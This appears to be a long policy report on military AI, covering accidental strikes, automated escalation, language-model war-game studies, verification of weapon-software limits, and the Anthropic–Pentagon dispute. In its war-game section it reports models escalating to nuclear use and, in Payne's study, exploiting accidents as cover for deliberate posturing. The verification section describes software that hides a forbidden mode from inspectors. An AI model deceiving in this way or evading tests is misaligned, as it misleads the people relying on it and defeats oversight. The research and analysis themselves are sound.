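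There is good evidence that armed forces sometimes hit the wrong targets and that foreign governments don't always accept that it was a mistake. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said its planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, but China rejected the explanation. The step from disbelief to retaliation is more speculative. China did not respond with force, and no publicly known AI error has led two states to fire on each other.

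### Proving that it was an accident

A can persuade B that the strike was an accident only by doing something that a deliberate attacker would be less likely to do. In terms of probability:

odds of an accident afterwards = odds beforehand × P(A's response | accident) / P(A's response | deliberate attack)

A state might blame the software whether the strike was an accident or an attack it ordered. If it is equally likely to do so in both cases, the statement should not change B's mind. Grounding every drone of that type is more convincing, because an attacker would want to keep using them. If an innocent state would ground its drones 80% of the time and an attacker 10% of the time, grounding is eight times as likely after an accident. It should then raise B's estimate of the chance of an accident from, say, 25% to 73%.

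Opacity makes it harder for A to provide such evidence. A's engineers could show B a faulty valve, but they may not know why a neural network caused the strike. If they don't, they cannot show that they have fixed the problem, so B has reason to fear another strike even if it believes the first was an accident. The best evidence would be the drone's software and its last images, which A will be reluctant to give an adversary. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that "black box" AI can hamper investigations into alleged violations of IHL, and a foreign government would usually have even less access than a state's own investigators. A state could also attack deliberately and blame its AI, which would make other states less likely to believe that real accidents were accidental.

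States have nevertheless managed serious accidents without this kind of proof. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. India took two days to acknowledge the launch and blamed a technical malfunction. An inquiry later blamed officers for departing from procedure, and India dismissed three of them. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate.

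India once accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan without starting a war, which is a good reason not to assume that an accident will lead to one. But that was a single unarmed missile in peacetime, and India could eventually say what had gone wrong and who was at fault. Pakistan's leaders would have had a harder decision if 20 drones had killed people during a border crisis and India had been unable to explain why.

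### Automated systems that react to each other

Suppose two states, A and B, both have automated defences along their shared border. One of A's drones drifts off course, and B's radar locks onto it. A's software classifies the lock as preparation for an attack and jams the radar. B's software classifies the jamming as the start of an attack and fires. Both defence systems have worked as designed, and the exchange has taken a few seconds.

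Whether such an exchange grows or dies out depends on how strongly the systems respond. If each response is k times as strong as the one before, the nth response is k^n times as strong as the original action. At one response every two seconds, the systems reach the 30th response in a minute. If k is 0.8, that response is only about 0.001 times as strong as the original action, so the exchange has almost stopped. If k is 1.2, it is about 237 times as strong. Real systems would not respond so regularly, but A still cannot rule out the danger by testing its own weapons, because k also depends on B's software, which A's engineers cannot test.

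People usually compare the risk of escalation to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A mutual fund company used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts that tracked US share prices. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones share index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest.

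The crash shows that programs following their own rules can together produce a result that none of their makers wanted. Such events are also hard to explain. US prosecutors took almost five years to charge a British trader whose false orders had contributed to the crash. But the comparison with war fails in several ways, some of which make war look more dangerous. After the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, the price of the contracts began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but no one can impose a pause on two hostile states or cancel a missile strike.

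Other differences suggest that a runaway interaction between automated systems is less likely in war than in trading. Trading programs can act thousands of times a second, whereas aircraft take minutes to arrive and launchers run out of missiles. Most weapons still need a person's permission to fire. No publicly known case exists of two states' automated weapons escalating a fight by themselves, so the case for this route to a crisis rests mainly on analogy. In 2003 a Patriot battery fired at a nonexistent missile before anyone could intervene, which is evidence for one step in such an escalation, but no enemy system responded.

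### Advice that leaders cannot check

A decision-support system could contribute to a crisis without controlling any weapon. It might merge reports from many sensors, estimate what an opponent is doing and offer leaders a short list of responses. Leaders with only a few minutes would have to choose from the list without examining the data behind it. If the estimate is wrong, or the list leaves out a peaceful option, they may escalate needlessly. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns of such lists and notes that AI systems often present wrong answers confidently. Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI could also overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots.

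In experiments, people have accepted wrong advice from machines, though the subjects were not heads of government. The usual example of how bad advice could lead to nuclear war is a false alarm. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missiles.

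The Soviet system was not a machine-learning model, and engineers could work out what had caused the false alarm. Petrov would not have been the one to order a nuclear launch, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported the warning as genuine. One success also does not show that people are reliable at catching false alarms. Five years later, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner despite having correct data.

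The Petrov case shows how a second source of information can help a person question a machine's warning. Petrov could compare the satellite warning with separate radar reports. If AI merged satellite and radar data into one assessment, an officer in his position might lose that check. But a better system might not have raised the alarm at all. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that US early-warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

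Political tension also affects how leaders should interpret an alarm. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being genuine. If a crisis has raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, the same alarm has a 91% chance of being genuine. Leaders who overestimate the danger will therefore trust the alarm too much, even if they know its exact error rates. They may not know the error rates of an opaque system in new conditions.

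The commander of US nuclear forces said in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander was describing the analysis of large data streams, not decisions to launch. This is compatible with Scharre and Depp's assessment in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

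### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran five models through three scenarios, ten times each. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns. On each turn, every nation could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

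All five models escalated at first, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation during the game. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs, the score jumped by more than 50% in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in the scenario with no initial conflict, but each game had almost 600 actions, so it averaged 1.2 strikes per game. GPT-4-Base, a version not trained to follow instructions or behave safely, chose nuclear strikes for about 7% of its actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results for 12 later models.

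The previous games had no human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. Players advised the US president during a confrontation near Taiwan, where a new AI weapon protected an American aircraft carrier. In the second move, they learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had misfired, killing members of China's maritime militia.

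GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The personalities of the simulated players had little effect on the models' choices, and describing everyone on a team as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference. The experts gave similar advice whether the researchers had told them the weapon was accurate or inaccurate, though 48 teams may be too few to reveal a small effect. The misfire makes the study especially relevant to accidents, but the players represented the state whose weapon had failed, so the results do not show how Chinese leaders would have interpreted the deaths.

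*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 two-player games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. Occasionally, the program replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player learned that this was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games.

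Players used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After nuclear threats or strikes, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had intensified a less extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

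Payne wrote the accident rule, so the accidents are not evidence that real systems would fail in this way. The models' responses to them are more informative. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents, and in one game Claude reasoned that an accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". B faces the same problem after A's drone strike, because A might take advantage of the first strike even if it was an accident.

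The newest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from eight models. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would repeat it all five times on about 44% of questions (0.85^5).

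| Study | Models and approximate release | Design | Nuclear results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Five models, 2023 | Eight nations, 14 turns | 0% to 0.21% of actions in the scenario without an initial conflict; about 7% for GPT-4-Base |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Three models, 2023–2024 | 48 expert teams; 80 simulated games per configuration | No nuclear options |
| Payne | Three models, 2025 | 21 two-player games | Tactical use in 95% of games |
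| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models, 2025–early 2026 | Multiple-choice questions, each asked five times | Threat or use in 8% to 23% of escalation answers |

The percentages in the last column are not comparable, because some are shares of actions, some of games and some of answers. They do not show that newer models are more dangerous than older ones. All the models in the table predate those that Kelly and colleagues tested, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

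The games also cannot show how often a real government would go to war. Real leaders have advisers who object and officers who may refuse orders, and they know that a mistake could kill their own families. Payne's models played fictional states in games with a winner, which may have made them take more risks. In most of these games a model made every decision, whereas a government is more likely to use one for analysis or advice. Small changes in wording can also affect a model's choices. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

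The games show that the models' advice can change abruptly under a deadline or from one run to the next. A government that consulted a model only once during a crisis might not learn that the model would have given different advice a minute later.

### Dependable weapons and deliberate unpredictability

Armed forces have strong reasons to avoid unpredictable weapons, which may miss their targets or kill friendly troops. They also adopt technology slowly, which leaves time to find faults before a weapon is in wide use. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the pace at which militaries can absorb AI matters more for reducing risk than the pace of AI development.

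But a commander who wants a dependable weapon may still get one that is dependable only in tests. In the border example, A's and B's systems might both have excellent records until they meet. Commanders may also accept flaws in wartime that they would reject in peacetime. If an opponent's drones attack too quickly for a crew to respond, a commander may reasonably prefer an automated defence with known flaws to none.

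A harder objection is that some unpredictability may prevent war. The economist Thomas Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance". An opponent may not believe a leader who threatens a nuclear war that would destroy both sides, but the leader can still frighten the opponent by creating a situation that might get out of control. On this view, automated weapons near a border could deter an invasion because nobody is sure what they would do.

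*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment that seems to support this. British members of parliament and members of the public were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened Britain with a nuclear attack if it intervened. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

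But this experiment tested automation, not unpredictability. The automated threat was presumably more credible because people expected the machine to attack if Britain intervened, and not otherwise. If the machine might attack anyway, Britain would have less reason to stay out. Payne's results also give little support for deliberate unpredictability. Gemini often described its unpredictability as an asset, but it won only four of its 12 games against other models, while Claude won eight.

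### Human control of nuclear weapons

Schwartz and Horowitz describe a precedent for automated nuclear retaliation, the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which monitored for signs of a nuclear attack. If the system could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer, so a person still made the final decision.

According to Jensen and colleagues, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all stated that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, leaving Israel and North Korea as the only nuclear-armed states that have not. The United States and China publicly agreed on the principle in November 2024. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* calls the consensus "broad but loose", because the wording differs from state to state.

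Perry World House notes that governments have not formally committed to renouncing AI launch decisions. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) adds that states lack a shared definition of "human control". One state might mean that a president personally weighs the evidence, while another might mean that an officer approves a recommendation within 30 seconds.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to United Nations records. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, although all four say that humans will control nuclear use. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. The resolution covers more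 than most of these states' own statements do, because command systems include the software that detects attacks and prepares options as well as the order to launch.

A promise that a person will make the final decision does not give that person better information or more time. The Arms Control Association proposes a binding commitment to human control, along with automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. It also wants nuclear powers to abandon postures that call for prompt retaliation. This last change would do the most to help a leader who receives a false alarm, because the leader could wait for evidence that did not come from the software. It would also be difficult to negotiate. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

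## Verifying limits on opaque software

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and let each side send inspectors to the other's bases to check. In most verified arms control so far, negotiators have limited something that people can count or measure, and inspectors have compared what they found with what the other state declared.

This can work even when the objects look alike. The 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and inspectors could not tell them apart from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that inspectors used a detector to measure neutrons from the warheads, whose configuration differed between the two missiles. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement.

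### Why software is harder to inspect

Suppose two rival states agree that their drones may attack only targets a person has chosen. The same drone could comply with or violate this agreement, depending on its software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, pointed out that many remotely controlled weapons might already find, track and prioritise targets while waiting for a "go" signal. Making them autonomous could then be as simple as changing a setting.

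*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), an early attempt to design practical inspections, lists three obstacles: the code is too complex to read, it leaves no visible sign that it is running, and states keep it secret. States can also change the code as soon as the inspectors leave, so passing an inspection is little evidence of compliance afterward.

Secrecy is a problem in all arms control, because access that reassures one state can expose the other's weaknesses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this can create a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, leaving its rival less certain and more likely to demand intrusive inspections. The paper is about monitoring the data centres that train AI, but the problem is probably worse for weapons, because an inspector who learns how a drone recognises tanks may also learn how to hide tanks from it.

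Opacity would remain a problem even if A disclosed everything. Suppose A hands over the drone, its code and the weights of its neural network, and the treaty also forbids autonomous attacks on people. The inspectors can see that the list of target labels does not include "person", but they cannot tell from the weights whether the network will mistake a man pushing a handcart for a military vehicle. Interpretability research might eventually help, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* finds that the field's methods do not yet provide conclusive evidence that experts would universally accept.

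A state knows how many warheads its missiles carry, but it may not know how its own neural network will behave, so it could sincerely declare that it is complying with a limit and still be wrong.

### Limits that outsiders can see

States could limit things that are visible from outside. The GGE's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) proposes restricting the types of targets an autonomous weapon may attack, where and for how long it may operate, and how many attacks it may make. Hardware can reveal some of these limits. A drone with a 20-minute battery cannot search for two hours, and a drone with one warhead can attack only once. B can also map A's strikes and notice any outside the agreed area.

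A could fit larger batteries after an inspection, or blame a strike outside the area on jamming. If only software enforces a limit, B may not learn that A has removed it until a drone exceeds it. Limits on target types are the hardest to check, because B cannot tell from a burnt-out civilian lorry whether the drone was programmed to attack lorries or misidentified this one.

A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to verify. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, notes that inspectors could look for bomb bays and underwing weapon mounts. But he accepts that such a ban is too late, since around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

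### Shared tests

A and B could agree on a standard set of trials and watch each other's drones go through them. The trials could expose a drone that often misidentifies targets or attacks without a command. But A and B would first have to agree on what to measure, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues find that current certification procedures are not very clear about which metrics to use for AI. They also note that some loitering weapons may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes, so inspectors might see only the mode that complies.

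A state could also cheat. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and make the engine run more cleanly during it. A state could hide a drone's autonomous mode in a similar way. If a secret 32-bit code activated the mode, inspectors who tried a million of the roughly 4.3 billion possible codes at random would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding it. A clean test record can support a bound on accidental failures, but not on behaviour designed to stay hidden during tests.

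Sharing results has its own risks. Marijan warns that too much openness about how a system works could show an opponent how to poison its data or interfere with it.

### Inspecting how states develop and review weapons

Inspectors could instead visit test ranges and factories and examine records of legal reviews. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials in autonomous mode, and that large-scale trials would be hard to hide. Their argument is weaker when a state is at war and can test new software in combat, or when a state makes small updates to a drone it already has.

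*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production for especially powerful new weapons as highly feasible within two to four years, but describes a lack of political will and the loss of privacy as likely large barriers. Inspectors could find an undeclared factory more easily than an undeclared mode in a weapon's software.

A weapons review may also no longer apply once the software changes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each autonomous system and the exact state of its model, and tying the review to that state. An unauthorised learning update would then be grounds for revoking the system's approval. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later study. A register would help a state control its own forces, though the state could still follow careful procedures and approve a bad weapon. A rival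 would still have to trust the officials who run the register.

Mittelsteadt suggested inspecting only the parts of a drone that control the use of force. Inspectors would trace every command that reaches the weapon-release system and check that each one comes from a person, without seeing navigation or other sensitive software. This would suit a large drone that drops bombs better than a one-way drone, which attacks by steering into its target. For a one-way drone, inspectors would also have to examine the steering, where much of the secret software is.

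He also proposed looking for AI chips, though he noted that ordinary processors can run AI too. This check is less useful now that some Ukrainian drones use AI to navigate, because finding an AI chip would not show that a drone chooses its own targets.

States are likely to resist any inspection that exposes their software. In September 2026, before the GGE adopted its final report, Turkey's delegate said for the record that nothing in the text should be taken to oblige states to share their "source code or training data sets" or other proprietary technology, according to a United Nations transcript. The December draft had only encouraged states to exchange legal-review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Turkey's reading would still allow methods that check software without revealing it.

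### Sealed records of attacks

Gubrud and Altmann's main proposal is to check attacks afterwards. For each attack, the control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands sent. The weapon would separately record when it fired. The state that made the attack would keep both records.

A program would then compute a hash of each record, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the original. Nobody can reconstruct the record from its hash. Tamper-resistant "glass boxes", whose design every party could examine, would store the hashes with the times of the command and the shot. An international organisation would collect the hashes and times. Months later, it could ask for the full record of an attack, compute its hash and compare it with the stored one. If the two matched, the record would be the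 original. If the shot came before the command, no person could have ordered it.

The organisation would not have to check every attack. If 5% of A's recorded attacks broke the rule and inspectors examined 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. But sampling covers only attacks recorded in the system, and A could keep some drones out of it. Altmann suggests looking for indirect signs of cheating, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

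Jamming is a more basic difficulty. Altmann proposes that weapons that destroy themselves in the attack send their data to the control station first, but a jammed drone cannot do this. With last-mile targeting, the station could still record the pilot clicking on a vehicle, but not whether the drone stayed on that vehicle after losing the link.

A record of a click also cannot show that the operator thought about the target, since an operator who approved every suggestion within a second would pass the check. Altmann expects the equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons, which is plausible for large drones but less so for cheap ones that armies use up by the thousand.

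### Proof that the tested model is the one deployed

Hashes can also link a test to a weapon. Inspectors would hash the model that passed the test and later compare that hash with the hash of the model on a drone. A match would show that A had not retrained or replaced the model, without revealing its weights. The hash would have to cover the settings too. Otherwise A could keep the same network but lower the score needed for an attack from 0.9 to 0.7.

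The inspectors need to know that the drone is reporting the hash of the software it actually runs. Mittelsteadt considered a sensor that would detect changes in the faint radiation that electronics emit. In research he cites, a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time. The sensor might not detect a retrained network of the same size, though, because the network would perform the same operations on different numbers.

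In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to AI chips that could prove how each chip is being used, or block forbidden uses. They think existing commercial designs would probably not be secure enough for agreements between rival states. Countries could design a new processor together, or each side could supply one of two processors whose outputs must match. An army would find the second arrangement difficult to accept in a weapon, because it would have to trust that its rival's processor could not disable its drones in a war.

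Inspectors would also have to check the processors themselves. If they thoroughly examined one finished device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices, but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100.

Aarne and Petrie call the use of this technology in drones "quite speculative". Nobody has shown how to turn arms control commitments into rules a chip can check, or how to stop an army from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war begins. A chip that only proves compliance would not prevent the swap, since a state could stop providing the proofs.

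Even a perfect proof would show only which model is on the drone. If the tests missed the case of the man with the handcart, every drone that passed the check would have the same flaw. Formal verification could add guarantees about a few narrow properties. Frequent updates would also undermine the method, because each one changes the hash and requires new tests.

### Confidence-building measures

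Confidence-building measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than limits on weapons. States could notify each other of accidents involving autonomous weapons, announce exercises or exchange information about how they test the weapons. Altmann points to the Vienna Document, under which European states and others exchange photographs of their major weapons, and suggests similar exchanges for uncrewed ones.

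These measures detect little that a state wants to hide, since it could report its harmless accidents and keep quiet about the rest. The measures can still be useful when both sides want to avoid an unintended war. India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022 and took two days to acknowledge it. If states had to report such accidents within an hour, a longer silence would at least be grounds for suspicion.

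Sealed records could make a notification more convincing. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes even without a treaty. If one of A's drones killed B's soldiers, A could release the record and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had changed it since the strike. This would prevent A from inventing a record after seeing how B reacted, though A could still have staged one in advance.

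### Whether unverifiable rules are worth having

Mittelsteadt argues that AI arms control "lacks teeth" without verification. Altmann explains that a state obeying a treaty could lose a war to one that secretly cheats, which gives even honest states a reason to cheat. The usual example of a treaty without verification is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

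In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They consider such agreements fragile. The number of new agreements with independent verification also fell, from 17 in the 1990s to none in the 2000s.

States have complied with other bans that have little or no verification. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, although none has compliance measures. Non-governmental organisations monitor the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues argue that because of the cluster munitions treaty, which has 111 signatories, using these weapons damages a state's reputation. But the United States, Russia and China did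 not sign it, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions openly.

Both sides can find support in a simple model. A state that cares only about its own advantage will comply if

gain from cheating < chance of detection × cost of being caught

If a state gains 1 by breaking a rule and loses 40 if caught, a 3% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is 10, the chance has to exceed 25%. Expanding bullets give an army little advantage, so a ban on them can hold even when violations are unlikely to be detected. Drones that keep attacking through jamming give a large advantage, so a limit on them needs a higher chance of detection. Violations are also harder to detect, because an autonomous strike can leave the same crater as a piloted one, whereas cluster munitions leave unexploded bomblets that anyone can find. The successful bans are therefore better precedents for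 limits with visible effects, such as where a weapon may operate, than for a rule about whether a human chose the target.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that a total ban on military AI is unworkable, but that states could prohibit some uses if they agreed clearly on which ones and could verify compliance. States decide how much verification is enough partly on political grounds. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from the science. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

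Paul Nitze, a US arms control negotiator, proposed that verification should detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond (quoted in Mittelsteadt). A few hidden autonomous drones would not matter much by this standard. It would be harder to meet if a state kept 10,000 drones under human control and then made them all autonomous with one update. Inspectors could hardly give warning of that, so the state's rivals would probably want similar software ready to respond.

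A rule can also restrain a state even if its rivals aren't convinced that it complies. Gubrud and Altmann want each country to write the ban into national law, penalize violations, and require soldiers to refuse to take part in them and to report them. Soldiers would have access that foreign inspectors are unlikely to get, but they would need protection from the governments they reported.

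## What governments require and what they have agreed

Each state decides for itself how predictable and explainable its weapons must be. A few governments have published their standards and named the officials who apply them. At the UN, states have spent about ten years looking for common rules. In September 2026 they agreed on a text, after arguing for months over whether to include the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable".

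### National standards

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each attack. Developers must show in realistic tests that a weapon works as anticipated, including against an opponent who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions from the operator. Engineers must retest the weapon if machine learning or an update changes how it operates.

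These requirements mostly concern predictability and robustness. The directive requires much less explainability. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and operators must be able to see the system's status. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's AI principles, one of which, "traceable", requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including data sources and documentation that they can audit. An armed force could meet all these requirements with a recogniser whose individual scores nobody can explain.

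Senior officials decide whether a weapon meets the standard. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. Supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming munitions are exempt. The officials can see classified test results, but they work for the organisation that wants the weapon, and the word "appropriate" sets no threshold for them to apply.

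Britain puts more weight on understanding. Its Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five principles for military AI. One requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and requires designers to build in the means of achieving it. This is broader than the American rule because it covers outputs as well as the technology. But the ministry wrote that complete transparency about how each system works is neither desirable nor practicable. Under a 2024 directive, JSP 936, senior officers in each part of the ministry are accountable for applying the principles, and the riskiest projects need approval from higher up.

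China's stated position is much less demanding. In a 2022 working paper for the GGE, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature is a form of unpredictability. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, as many readers of the paper assume, the ban would cover almost nothing, because few armies want a weapon they cannot switch off. A drone that does not learn during use can also surprise its users, but it would lack the fifth feature. The paper would allow other autonomous weapons if they are reliable and people can suspend them at any time, but it does not say how a state should test this or who should judge the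 results.

Two voluntary declarations use similar language. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) calls for data sources, design procedures and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit, and for training so that users understand what a system can and cannot do. The *Blueprint for Action* (2024), from the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), goes further, saying that relevant personnel should be able to adequately understand, explain, trace and trust a system's outputs. The inclusion of trust is odd because people often trust such outputs too readily already.

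### Anthropic and the Pentagon

National rules generally leave it to the armed forces to decide whether software is dependable enough for a weapon. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using, disputed this in early 2026 when it sought assurances that the military would not use the models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Varella (2026) quotes him in an account of the GGE's March session in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

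Amodei did not oppose such weapons in principle. In the statement, he accepted partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. Anthropic's objection was therefore about the state of the technology, and better test results could in theory remove it.

The Pentagon replied that it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Officials said they had no interest in the two uses Anthropic feared, but would not let a company restrict military operations more than the law does. When Anthropic kept its conditions, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

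Both sides have a reasonable case. Anthropic knows more than its customer about how its models fail. Kelly and colleagues later found that even the best models answered some easy questions inconsistently. But an elected government, unlike a company, is accountable for how it fights. The Pentagon also has its own procedure for judging autonomous weapons, though Anthropic could not check how strictly officials would apply it.

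The government issued two versions of the designation under separate laws, and courts have ruled differently on them. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that a federal court in California found in August that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

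These rulings concern free speech and the security of supply, so they do not settle whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon. The government's security argument is also partly about predictability, because when a supplier changes a model, earlier test results become out of date.

### Four words in a draft

At the UN, states argued over what all states should require. In 2023 the parties to the CCW told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The elements could later become a treaty or a political declaration, or lead to no agreement. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected them in a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on.

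An early version would have required states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The people responsible for using the weapons would have had to understand the explanation, so a fault report that only the manufacturer's engineers could follow would not have been enough.

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 contained a weaker phrase, that a weapon's effects should be "adequately anticipated and controlled". Anticipating effects is much the same as predicting them, so the phrase keeps most of the requirement for predictability. But a commander can anticipate what a drone will do without records of how it was built or an explanation of why it selected a target, so the phrase doesn't require either.

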